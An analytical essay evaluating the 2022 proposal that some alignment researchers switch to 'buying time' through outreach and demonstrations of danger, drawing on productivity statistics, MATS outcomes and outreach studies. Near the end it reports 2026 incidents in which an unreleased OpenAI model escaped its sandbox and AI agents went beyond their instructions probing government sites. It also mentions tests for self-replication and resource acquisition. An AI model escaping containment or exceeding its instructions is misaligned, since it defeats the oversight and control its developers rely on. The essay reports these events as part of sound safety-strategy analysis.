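Larsen and colleagues believed alignment research was heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for most of the output, whereas the arithmetic so far has treated every researcher as equally productive. They found it plausible that the best researchers were more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. Delaying AGI by a year gives those few people another year too, so a median researcher might do more for alignment by helping to cause a delay than by continuing with research.

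This is an argument from comparative advantage. If a top researcher is twice as good as a median one at buying time but 50 times as good at research, the top researcher should stay in research and the median one should switch.

The authors illustrated the claim with a chart of impact against percentile, with one curve for technical research and another for buying time. They meant the research curve to be more heavy-tailed. They called the chart a rough approximation and based it on their beliefs rather than data.

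They also listed the skills needed for technical alignment research: abstract thinking, inventing and formalising new ideas, working with little guidance, concentrating on the hard parts of the problem and tolerating long periods of confusion. Their list for buying time was general research ability, designing experiments, building on other people's ideas, responding to feedback, experience of ordinary machine-learning research, understanding how capabilities researchers think, and good communication. They thought a typical SERI MATS scholar could write something like the goal misgeneralisation paper or run a good outreach event, but could not produce a major conceptual advance or a new research agenda.

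The authors thought that after perhaps 6 to 12 months of trying to solve alignment, it is often easy to tell whether someone has a reasonable chance of being among the best. They proposed that people with such a chance should continue and that the others should switch to buying time. They most wanted to move people who had tried for years without finding a promising idea, or who had good reason to think that others were better at alignment research.

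### How much cheaper does this make switching?

Suppose 12 of the 240 researchers, or one in twenty, each do as much as 50 median researchers, and the other 228 are median researchers. Together they do as much as 828 median researchers. With ten years to go, the break-even delay for a median researcher falls from 15 days to a little over four. One of the top twelve would have to delay AGI by about seven months to break even.

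The effect on the whole proposal is just as large, but it depends on who leaves:

| Top researchers among the 90 who switch | Total delay needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 2 years |
| 2 | 2.9 years |
| 3 | 4 years |
| 4 or 5, as expected if the 90 are chosen at random | About 6 years |

If the field can identify its best people perfectly, 90 researchers can switch with a fifth of the original loss to research. Each top researcher who switches by mistake adds about a year to the delay the group must cause. The argument therefore works only if researchers' contributions to alignment research vary greatly and someone can tell who the top researchers are.

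### Is alignment research that unequal?

Scientific output is unequal. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of people with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every hundred people with one paper, about 25 had two and 11 had three. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese fitted the same kind of curve to posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, and found that an exponent of 2.3 worked best. By that curve, 80 people wrote one post in six months, 16 wrote two, six wrote three, about three wrote ten or more, and probably nobody wrote 50.

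One of McAleese's readers cited another rule of thumb, Price's law, by which half of a field's output comes from the square root of its number of contributors. In a field of 240, about 15 people would do half the work, each producing 15 times as much as the average person outside that group. The break-even delay for someone outside the top 15 would then be eight days.

However, counts of papers and posts are a poor guide to the value of research. A single idea that works could matter more than everything else the field has written, in which case even a factor of 100 would be too low. But prolific researchers often have assistants and co-authors whose work adds to their totals, so part of their apparent lead is other people's work. Nobody yet knows which approach to alignment will succeed, so nobody can measure the value of past work directly. The counts make a factor of 10 or 15 easy to believe,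 but the authors' factor of 50 to 100 is a judgement about whose ideas will matter in the end.

McAleese also found that doubling the number of contributors doubles the total number of posts, because a larger field has proportionally more people at every level, including the top. This strengthens the case for recruitment. If one recruit in twenty is worth 50 median researchers and the others are worth one each, the average recruit is worth about three and a half. A median researcher would then do more for alignment by recruiting one extra person than by doing their own research, and may find that easier than delaying AGI.

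### Can anyone identify the best researchers early?

The authors admitted that feedback in alignment research is poor, and that they saw no reliable way to pick out the future stars from among the most promising tenth of junior researchers. But they thought it relatively easy to tell who is in the top 10 to 20%. If they were right, the plan can work without anyone knowing exactly who the twelve are, because the field could keep its most promising 48 people in research and still have 192 others from whom to find 90.

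Even a small chance of misjudging a researcher adds a lot to the expected loss. If a researcher who looks average has a 2% chance of becoming one of the best, the expected loss to research from their switching about doubles, and the break-even delay rises from four days to nearly nine. At 5%, the same chance as for a researcher picked at random, the break-even delay is back to 15 days.

A year may also be too short a test. In a separate LessWrong discussion, one reader said they had heard from researchers that it is hard to judge a person's research on less than six months of work, and that one to two years is more realistic. The same reader said a researcher who had tried to train others thought people have about five years' worth of bad ideas to get through before they start having good ones. If so, a test at 6 to 12 months will reject some people who would have done well later. Short timelines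 limit this loss. If AGI is ten years away, someone who needs five years to become productive will contribute only half as much before it arrives as someone who is already productive.

SERI MATS, the programme Larsen attended in 2022, is now called MATS and has studied how well it chooses its fellows. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that a standard coding test modestly predicted which applicants were selected. In an earlier cohort, the test had failed to predict how mentors rated the fellows once they were doing research. Mentors only rated people who had got in, which can hide a real link between test scores and ratings, and a coding test reveals much less than a year of watching someone do research. The result therefore counts against sorting people before they have tried research, which Larsen and the other authors did not propose. It doesn't show whether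 their own test would work.

### Is influence more unequal still?

In another reply to Akash Wasil's copy of the post, Emrik doubted that people's contributions to buying time would be more equal than their contributions to research. Emrik thought the scarce resource was social influence, which tends to accumulate because well-known people find it easiest to attract more attention. A few people might then cause most of the delay, just as a few people do most of the research.

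In the example above, the average researcher does about three and a half times as much research as the median one, so the delay a median researcher must cause to justify switching falls from 15 days to four. If people's ability to buy time is equally unequal, a median person also causes only about 29% of the average delay, which cancels the advantage of switching that comes from unequal research. If influence is even more unequal than research, the case for a median researcher to switch is weaker than under the original calculation.

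Emrik still thought that most top alignment researchers should stay in research, since the traits that make someone a great researcher only partly overlap with those that make them influential. Larsen and colleagues had raised the possibility that time-buying work was heavy-tailed. They expected it to be less heavy-tailed than research, but conceded that building good evaluations and demonstrations might be more heavy-tailed than running interpretability experiments.

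Who should switch probably depends on the method of buying time. Many competent people can turn a theoretical worry into an experiment, but far fewer can get the head of an AI company to listen. By the earlier arithmetic, changing what whole companies do appears to be worth much more than changing individual minds. So the median researcher is most likely to have a comparative advantage in the technical kinds of time-buying work, which also differ least from what they already do.

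Other readers disputed the chart. Oliver Habryka, who drew a rival version, guessed that perhaps some people around the 70th percentile should do more to buy time. Max Clarke, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, wanted to reverse the curves and rank people by social rather than technical competence. Clarke reasoned that failing at technical research usually does no more harm than going into web development, so research is the safer recommendation for most people.

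### Would alignment lose its best engineers?

The most detailed objection to the skill lists came from Adam Gleave, in a comment collected in *All of AdamGleave's Comments + Replies*. Gleave is the founder of FAR.AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), and in 2022 sat on the board of the Fund for Alignment Research, which tries to develop and expand new alignment agendas. Gleave liked many of the proposed projects but thought the skills listed for buying time were mostly those of any successful researcher, especially one who runs machine learning experiments. Only a few, such as communication, seemed to make someone better suited to buying time.

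If people followed the list, the strongest experimenters would leave. Gleave thought this would be bad even if current experimental work on alignment were useless, an assumption Gleave strongly rejected. The people who can "generate and formalize novel ideas" would still need excellent engineers and experimenters to implement them.

Gleave's objection exposes a conflict between the authors' two ways of choosing people. Their test selects researchers who have tried and failed to find promising ideas, but the skills they list are those of capable experimenters. Some people fit both descriptions, but a person who lacks original ideas can still be indispensable to someone who has them. The arithmetic above omits this because it counts each researcher's output separately. Suppose that losing a median engineer makes one top researcher 10% less productive. The field then loses the equivalent of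 five median researchers on top of the engineer's own work, and the break-even delay rises from four days to about 26.

How often this happens depends on what the engineers do next. An engineer who spends the following year building a demonstration of deception still learns how deception works, and the top researcher can use the results, but one who spends it arranging retreats stops contributing to research. The authors said that grounding alignment arguments in experiments required little beyond technical skill, whereas direct outreach also required interpersonal skill, caution, good judgement and knowledgeable advisers. Gleave's objection therefore applies most strongly to good experimenters who would give up experiments for outreach.

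Gleave also estimated that close to half of the field was already buying time, including much of the work on benchmarks and demonstrations of failure. Gleave thought such work could be very powerful when done well, but worried that people were drifting into it by default and that there was already too much of it. If so, the next capable experimenter should do the opposite of what the authors advised.

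Shah thought about half of the proposed interventions were great, but that the way to do them was to join the safety and governance teams at AI developers, which were already doing them and were better placed than anyone else. So whether a researcher has a comparative advantage in buying time might depend on whether they could get such a job, as well as on their ability.

### Who would answer the call?

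Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, replied to Akash Wasil's copy of the post that anyone it persuaded to switch was "pretty likely not a good fit" for ambitious time-buying work. Kulveit also wrote that the post reinvented AI governance under another name. Kulveit thought that the valuable people were those who understood both the technical and strategic problems, and that an influx of people who understood neither could easily do harm.

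Kulveit worries that the people who switch may be the less experienced ones, because those who have thought hard about AI strategy already have views and are less likely to change careers over a forum post. A general appeal can also attract the wrong people even if its reasoning is correct. But Kulveit offered no evidence of who responded, and Larsen and his co-authors had changed their own minds only a few months earlier, after encouraging nearly everyone they met to work on the core technical problem. Selecting applicants for particular projects would address much of the risk, but the percentage targets, which Kulveit singled out as likely to be counterproductive, involve no such selection.

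A critic in the separate LessWrong discussion rejected dividing people into types. The critic argued that a person can do more than one thing, and that people who buy time should think more about the technical problem, because understanding it would make them better at their own work even if they never solved it. The reader who had passed on the view about five years of bad ideas replied that people learn different skills at very different rates, and that serious research takes so much time that even doing it as a hobby amounts to a career change.

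If all 240 researchers spent three-eighths of their time on delay, the total effort would be the same as if 90 of them switched completely. But this would also take three-eighths of the best researchers' time, so the delay needed would be six years rather than 1.2. It therefore makes sense to keep the few exceptionally good researchers on research full time, as recommended in the 2022 argument. Most of the others could move back and forth, which would keep their technical knowledge fresh and let them correct a mistaken choice.

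### What happened to the supply of researchers?

In 2022, about three-quarters of the people McAleese counted in AI safety did technical work. By his 2025 recount, that share had fallen to about 55%, because the number of non-technical people had grown fivefold. One reader thought the 2022 non-technical count was nearly twice the true number, which would make the growth about ninefold.

This looks like a move in the direction the authors wanted, but the number of technical staff did not fall. The trend McAleese fitted in 2022 implied 484 technical staff in 2025, and he counted 620. The later count included more organisations, which may explain part of the difference. It still missed people who worked on safety at institutions that did not describe themselves as safety organisations. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, put its technical staff at about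 18, while McAleese had counted 10.

The split between technical and non-technical work also differs from the split between research and buying time. The technical total for 2025 included 100 people at three organisations that evaluate models: 50 at the UK AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. The authors would have counted most of that work as buying time. The non-technical total included 50 people at the European AI Office, many of whom had probably never been alignment researchers.

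The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the clearest case of a switch in the figures. McAleese listed it with ten technical staff until 2024, and from then on with five people doing advocacy. But the field seems to have changed mostly through new people and organisations joining it.

Training programmes helped to supply AI safety researchers. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reported that MATS had trained 446 fellows over four years and that about 80% of its alumni were working directly on AI safety or security. But *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reported that only 61% of one cohort were working full-time on AI safety within five months of the programme, while 17% had not found a job. A third were doing independent research, and just 6% had joined technical safety organisations.

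Some of these fellows did more than Larsen and colleagues expected of the typical scholar. About 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research and Timaeus, which works on interpretability. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, several alumni reported founding organisations to pursue particular research agendas. These founders were a minority, as one would expect in a heavy-tailed field, so they don't refute that view of the median scholar. But they show what a programme could lose by sending people away too early.

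Later surveys of alumni are harder to interpret. In MATS's survey from the third quarter of 2025, 64% to 83% of respondents from the 2024 cohorts (6.0 and 6.1) had published something since the programme, compared with 33% to 40% of those from the two latest cohorts. The latest fellows had less time to publish, and alumni who were doing well were more likely to respond.

These figures cannot rule out a drain on technical research. Without the 2022 argument, the field might have grown faster, and if ten of the best researchers had left, a count of 620 would barely have changed. The shortages that employers report are of senior people. A review of the field's hiring needs, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2026, projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety fellowships that year, but described a lack of experienced researchers to supervise them. It also found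 that recent advances in AI had increased employers' demand for senior people. A newly trained experimenter who switches to buying time is therefore probably easier to replace than in 2022, while an experienced one who could have supervised several others is a greater loss. MATS has also begun to train people for other work, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a track for those who want to found organisations or build up the field.

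## Can outreach to AI researchers slow a company down?

Larsen and colleagues listed direct outreach to AGI researchers as one of the three most important ways to buy time. A conversation delays AGI only if it changes what a researcher believes, the new belief changes what the researcher does, and that in turn changes what the company does. If each step succeeds one time in five, fewer than one conversation in a hundred affects a company. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether outreach changes researchers' beliefs, less on whether it changes their behaviour, and very little on whether it changes what companies do.

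### Do conversations change beliefs?

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates asked when they expected AGI, presented two arguments about its dangers and discussed their objections. The first argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 accepted the first argument.

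Five or six months later, Gates contacted 86 of them again, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work.

Those figures are high for one conversation with a stranger, but the study had no comparison group, and the follow-up question did not ask which beliefs had changed or in which direction. The sample may also have been unusually receptive. Gates said the invitation emails did not mention AI safety, so they did not attract only people who already cared about it. But very few people replied, and Gates thought this biased the sample towards friendly people. Friendly people may also overstate an interview's effect when the interviewer asks about it.

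Reading seems to change researchers' minds less than conversation does. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Each read one of four short pieces, assigned at random, and rated nine statements about AI before and after. Three pieces warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each piece, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

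Field's survey also shows that a general expression of concern can mean little. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone who holds both views is unlikely to slow down their own research.

Field's survey gives some support to one premise of the outreach plan, Larsen and colleagues' view that some researchers had never heard the basic arguments. Only 21% of those surveyed were reasonably familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who were already worried may read more about AI safety.

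The choice of material also matters, and the alignment community's taste is a poor guide to what will appeal to AI researchers. Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at major AI conferences, to rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field and disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on existential risk. A series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard came second to last, although *Ways to buy time* had listed it as a good example of a resource that makes the risks concrete.

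But the ratings measured how much people liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. One reader pointed out that Steinhardt's posts contain little about AI risk, so they may have been rated highest because they avoided the subject researchers needed to be persuaded about.

### Do people act on what they believe?

Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Germany, had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety with academics, mostly other PhD students. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he reported that they were more open to the arguments than he had expected. Many acknowledged the problem and asked how they could help. But even those who thought the problem was very serious rarely changed what they did, and were often more interested in describing their existing research as safety work.

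Their reasons were practical, since a PhD student needs publications in respected venues to get the next job and AI safety was not yet an established academic subject. Professors and postdocs, who had more invested in their current fields, tended to be the most dismissive, though Hobbhahn had spoken to only a few. He stopped trying to convert people and began explaining why some researchers worked on the problem, then suggesting projects close to his listeners' own work.

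When Hobbhahn reviewed the piece about a year later, he was talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society. He found them much more receptive, but guessed that fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed their actions. This is roughly consistent with the 15% in Gates's interviews, since "something new at work" can be as small as reading a few papers.

Arkose, a non-profit, tried outreach on a larger scale. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-to-one calls, averaging 37 minutes, with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals. The callers introduced the risks, discussed research related to each person's expertise and suggested jobs or funding. Arkose reported that 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety.

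That percentage covers only the 52% who gave feedback immediately after the call. It amounts to about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to. Their answers at the end of a friendly call are also closer to intentions than actions. A better sign is that 114 people set themselves goals and agreed to let Arkose check on their progress.

Arkose closed in 2025 because it could not raise money. Funders gave it little or no explanation, and it could only guess that they worried poor outreach would put senior researchers off. Despite encouraging feedback, Arkose could not persuade the main AI safety funders that its calls were a good use of money, though this doesn't show that the calls failed.

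Getting people to talk was difficult. Arkose's emails had a response rate of 2.3%, or about 23 replies per 1,000 invitations. If every reply led to a call and the calls worked as well as Gates's interviews, about 12 of those 23 people would report a lasting change in their beliefs and three or four would do something new at work.

These numbers are far too small to delay AGI through individual decisions. Making up for one lost alignment researcher could mean cancelling out the work of about 125 capabilities researchers. If 15% of conversations led to a new action, and one in ten of those actions was quitting capabilities research permanently, finding 125 such people would take more than 8,000 conversations, or about 40 years at Arkose's rate of 200 calls a year.

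Outreach looks much better as a way to recruit alignment researchers, which was Arkose's aim. One good recruit from several hundred calls seems achievable, and would make up for an average researcher leaving research to make the calls. Arkose also spoke to experienced people, who are now hard for safety employers to hire. But recruiting is the usual community-building work that Larsen and colleagues wanted fewer people to do, so evidence that it works does little to support their proposal.

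Nearly all the people in these studies also worked outside the leading developers. About two-thirds of Gates's interviewees were in academia, and fewer than ten worked at companies with under 500 employees, which in early 2022 included OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2022 posts recommended the advice of Gates and Hobbhahn but noted that it concerned academics, whereas the writers were most excited about reaching AGI researchers at the leading companies.

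### How many people can make the case?

Rohin Shah of DeepMind doubted that enough people could argue the case well. He had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on AI alignment, and only two gave one that he did not find clearly flawed. One of them argued that AI had a non-trivial chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other only that the worry was speculative but worth investigating.

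The arguments often failed against an obvious objection. InstructGPT seemed to do what its users wanted whenever it could, so why wouldn't a larger version do the same? Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, had tried a similar experiment and often saw people misquote the machine-learning literature or treat an unusual result as settled. An AI researcher would quickly notice such mistakes.

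Shah guessed that about 50 people in the world could pass his test, or perhaps 20 if they had to write the argument in advance, without adjusting it to his objections. A reader replied that most people had never tried to learn this skill. The reader could not yet convince Shah either, but expected to be able to after one to three months of preparation. Shah agreed that this was possible but did not think most people who wanted to do outreach would make the effort.

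The test measured whether an argument satisfied a demanding expert, not whether it would persuade an ordinary engineer. Shah accepted that flawed arguments could convince people, but doubted this would do any good. In his experience, people who said AI safety was important mostly did nothing about it, and those with mistaken beliefs about the danger would look for useless solutions. Chan thought Shah was underestimating the value of a general feeling that AI risk is real. Shah replied that such a feeling could make developers more willing to accept the alignment tax, but could also lead people to focus on the wrong danger. They might agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, for example, and see no reason to worry about general-purpose models.

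They disagreed less than it first seemed. Shah mainly claimed that hundreds of people could not usefully do this work, and Chan conceded that it would not scale. Larsen and colleagues had not expected outreach to have room for many people either, so all of them could accept a small number of skilled people talking to AGI researchers.

Shah preferred the companies' own safety teams because their members do not have to work around confidentiality rules and know which safety standards the company could follow. Chan agreed that joining such a team was one of the best ways to buy time, but argued that some people are much better at writing and teaching than at research. He also thought outsiders could publish a serious analysis of OpenAI's main alignment plan. Many people criticised the plan in conversation, but he did not think anyone had published such an analysis, and he knew perhaps five to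 ten people who could.

Advising a whole field to join AI companies also has limits, since OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had only about 55 technical safety staff between them in 2022 and could hardly have hired another 90 at once. But for those who could get such a job, joining removed the hardest part of outreach, which is turning a researcher's change of mind into a change in what the company does.

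### What do researchers at the companies already believe?

By 2025 many people at the leading developers already knew about the danger. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading developers and four who had left them. Twenty thought that one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI was that AI systems could take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement.

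All the current company researchers said they regularly discussed the subject with colleagues and that their employers encouraged this. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves. The academics were more sceptical, and some said talking about such scenarios could damage their reputations.

Seven people cannot represent thousands of employees. Only 25 of the 182 invited researchers took part, and Field and colleagues found some of them through contacts from the MATS programme. People who think such scenarios are plausible may be more likely to join these companies. Still, the interviews suggest that lack of awareness was no longer the main reason the companies kept going.

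Several interviewees pointed to commercial pressure instead. A start-up founder said many researchers think mostly about superintelligence, but their companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and show investors growing revenue. The researchers also disagreed about what to do, including whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that trigger a strong response when an AI system crosses them. One company researcher thought fixed limits would soon look silly.

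Outreach that only raises concern therefore no longer adds much at these companies. To slow them down, outreach has to offer researchers a specific action that they will agree to and that is feasible for their employer. The 2022 plan included both persuading people that there is a problem and offering them feasible actions, but most of the evidence since then is about persuasion.

### Which people should make which decisions?

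John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, put a similar criticism to Larsen in a discussion that Akash Wasil moderated and published in early 2023. Wentworth said the original post made him picture people running around and spreading the message at random. He thought that about 80% of the value lay in working out which people should make which decisions, and then contacting them.

He compared outreach to selling software to hospitals. A seller could advertise in medical magazines, or it could list the hospitals, find out who decides on purchases at each one and approach those people directly. If the goal is to stop a developer publishing its advances, an outreach worker should find out who decides what the company publishes. This may not be the chief executive, because a small group of employees often controls such decisions in practice. The people who decide also need to follow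 the reasoning, since someone who only vaguely accepts that AI is dangerous will not know what to publish.

Larsen agreed that approaching decision-makers directly was much more effective per unit of effort. But he thought their decisions mattered so much that even influencing them indirectly was worthwhile. He believed OpenAI had only about a hundred employees, with few steps between an engineer and the leadership, so good ideas could spread through conversation. Wentworth accepted that with a hundred people one might as well talk to all of them. OpenAI has since grown far beyond that size, which makes Larsen's approach harder.

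Wentworth thought Larsen's defence was an example of what he called the "epsilon fallacy", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. A novice programmer might spend a week making a slow program 0.3% faster and justify it by saying that any improvement is good, or that a hundred more like it will add up. The programmer could have doubled the program's speed with much less effort by finding the part that was causing the delay. Similarly, making one junior engineer more worried may help, but it could still be a poor use of a week. Larsen thought he was probably making mistakes of this kind.

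When Wentworth pressed him for specific decisions, Larsen listed how far to scale up a model, whether to coordinate with rivals at a critical moment, and when to use a system internally or release it. The one change he wanted immediately was for companies to stop publishing capabilities research. Beyond that, he could not predict what situation a company would face, so he wanted its staff to think more clearly about the risks in general. This worried Wentworth. If the people doing outreach did not know which decisions mattered, he saw little reason to expect that they would reach the right people or that those people would know what to do.

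Other readers saw problems with going straight to decision-makers, who are busy, already have many people trying to influence them, and have learned to be on their guard. Talking to ordinary researchers first is good practice. One reader would rather have one manager who deeply understood the difficulty of alignment than five who each agreed to delay some publications by six months, because that manager would apply that understanding to every later decision.

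Koen Holtman, an alignment researcher who replied to *Ways to buy time*, agreed with Wentworth that anyone worried about a particular company should focus on its management. But he doubted that the companies could control what happened to the technology, because when one developer withheld a model, someone else quickly released an equally good one. If so, even a decision by management to slow down may buy very little time.

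Wentworth's approach has the practical advantage that its results are easier to check. An outreach worker who wants a company to stop publishing a certain kind of research can see within a year or two whether it has stopped, whereas someone trying to improve how a company thinks could spend ten years without knowing whether the work was having any effect.

### Can worried employees change a large company?

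Wentworth also argued that changing many employees' beliefs might hardly affect a company. Everyone in a small organisation can see whose work is valuable, but managers in a large one cannot follow everything, so they promote people for achievements that are easy to recognise. He said this is why Google engineers work on shiny new features rather than fixing bugs whose importance is hard to demonstrate. Those who succeed under this system resist changes to it, and newcomers copy them.

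He thought these incentives came largely from outside and were similar across companies, so even managers had little control over them. He therefore believed that organisations of more than about a hundred people rarely become more competent. More often, a new organisation replaces the old one, or a well-run part of it grows until it dominates the rest. Economic rewards for reform have seldom been enough to change this, so a few outsiders with good arguments would find it very hard to do so.

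Larsen replied that a company would not need a new culture, because if everyone there knew that training too large a model would kill them all, even employees who otherwise cared only about promotion would have a personal reason to prevent it.

That would probably work if the danger were certain and everyone agreed on where it began. Employees have much less reason to hold back if they think there is a 10% chance of disaster, disagree about which model will be dangerous and expect a rival to build it anyway. The 2025 interviews describe a situation closer to the second case. Wentworth added that safety tests could make matters worse by rewarding teams for building products that pass them, even if the products are unsafe. He considered a ban on publishing capabilities research easier to maintain, because everyone can see when someone breaks it.

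Wentworth described Larsen's real aim as turning a developer into a competent organisation that takes existential risk seriously, and thought this would probably require educating most of its employees. Larsen agreed with this description and admitted that the original post had not made the aim clear. By the end, they still disagreed about whether it was achievable.

### Would an employee halt a training run?

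Wasil asked Larsen to make up a story in which an ordinary employee's concern made a difference. In Larsen's story, OpenAI and DeepMind are racing to build AGI. A junior OpenAI employee who runs tests during training sees on a graph that a system is rapidly becoming far more intelligent than people. The employee stops the run and shows the graph to the company's leaders, who immediately warn DeepMind. Both companies stop scaling and use the roughly human-level systems they already have to solve alignment before anyone else catches up. Larsen guessed they would have about six months.

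The employee's concern affects only the first part of the story. After that, the leaders must believe the graph, give up their advantage by telling a rival, and trust the rival to stop as well. The employee also needs the authority to halt an expensive run, and a test that shows the danger in time. A company could meet both needs with a rule that anyone who sees a certain result must stop the run. The rule would work even if the employee on duty had never heard of existential risk.

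OpenAI did halt training in 2026, though for different reasons. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published that August, attributed the decision to slow down to a security incident involving the AI start-up Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

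OpenAI paused again in September, hours after disclosing that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. It promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again.

These pauses show that a large developer can stop training despite commercial pressure, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Wentworth's argument. But the reasons OpenAI gave in August were an incident and a threshold it had already set. People inside the company had to write that threshold and test models against it, so the episode supports Shah's advice to join such teams more than it supports outreach from outside.

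Employees may still have played a part. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting before the September halt. This followed resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers and disclosures about AI agents breaking out of their sandboxes. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had also signed a public statement calling for tools to pace AI development.

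The effect of this pressure is hard to separate from the effect of the incidents, which alarmed both employees and leaders. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui noted that heavy use of its Astra model had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan, so it may have lost less than usual by slowing down. Some employees resigned or spoke out, but nobody seems to have traced how many of them first took the danger seriously because an alignment researcher had talked to them.

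## Do demonstrations of danger delay anything?

OpenAI halted training in 2026 because of things its models had done or seemed able to do. Larsen and colleagues had hoped that evidence of danger would have this effect, and they expected it to buy time in two ways. A striking result, if many AI researchers saw and believed it, could convince the field that the problem was real and make researchers more cautious about whatever they built. A test could also show that a particular model was dangerous and lead its developer to hold it back, which would require only that the developer run the test and act on it.

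### The agent that ran past the coin

The authors cited *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) as an example of a persuasive result. Besides the maze with the cheese, the researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Running right and reaching the coin had always earned the same reward, so training had not settled which was the goal.

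Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through a level: that it is pursuing some reward, or that it is a mechanism with no goal. The agent has misgeneralised if its score is low and the first explanation is more likely. They consider this more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent can do much more damage than one that walks into walls.

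Another of their experiments comes closer to what alignment theorists feared. The researchers trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for opening chests, each of which used up a key. When they moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned no reward.

A sceptical engineer could also find these results reassuring. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which Rohin Shah co-wrote, replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to teach the agent to reach them anywhere. These remedies work because the researchers knew which two goals the agent might confuse. Nobody could list every possible confusion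 for a general-purpose model, but that is an argument about future systems, and the demonstration was supposed to make such arguments unnecessary.

The experiment did lead to more alignment research. *CoinRun* (2023) proposed a method that lets an agent adjust to the new levels without further information about rewards. No developer is known to have slowed down because of the result.

### Would the best-known demonstration be an accurate one?

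In a reply to *Ways to buy time*, Shah thought that demonstrations would probably do net harm if many people produced them. Some of the "alignment failures" would have little to do with how he expected alignment to fail, and he thought the discussion would be dominated by the most viral demonstration, which would not be the most accurate.

Even careful work can mislead in this way. A short clip of the agent running past a coin suggests it never collects one. When *CoinRun* repeated the training, the agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent probably still hit most of those coins by accident. An accurate account needs that comparison, and it is much less likely to spread than the clip.

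As with outreach, Shah's worry was about scale. When Lawrence Chan suggested doing this work with one of the companies that train the largest models, Shah agreed that it could succeed. His view is compatible with the five or more teams the authors had imagined. His objection also applies mainly to demonstrations meant to change general opinion, since a test result sent to the model's developer doesn't have to be popular.

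### From Magma to METR

The authors' example of such a test was the Evaluations Project, led by Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center. Besides deception, the test in their story about the invented developer Magma might have shown that the model had the power to change the world or that it pursued the wrong goal outside its training conditions. *Ways to buy time* predicted that a video game planned by the company Encultured would serve the same purpose, because a developer could put its system into the game and watch for deception or attempts to gain power.

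The project became known as ARC Evals. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources. OpenAI reported in the system card that these versions were ineffective at both. This was the first prominent case resembling the Magma story, and the model passed. Later that year the team left the Alignment Research Center and took the name METR.

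By then METR was also recommending what precautions different results should require, and how companies or governments might build policies around them, Barnes said in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). These became known as responsible scaling policies. In them, a company decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability, so it doesn't have to improvise as Magma does. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside organisations that would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company.

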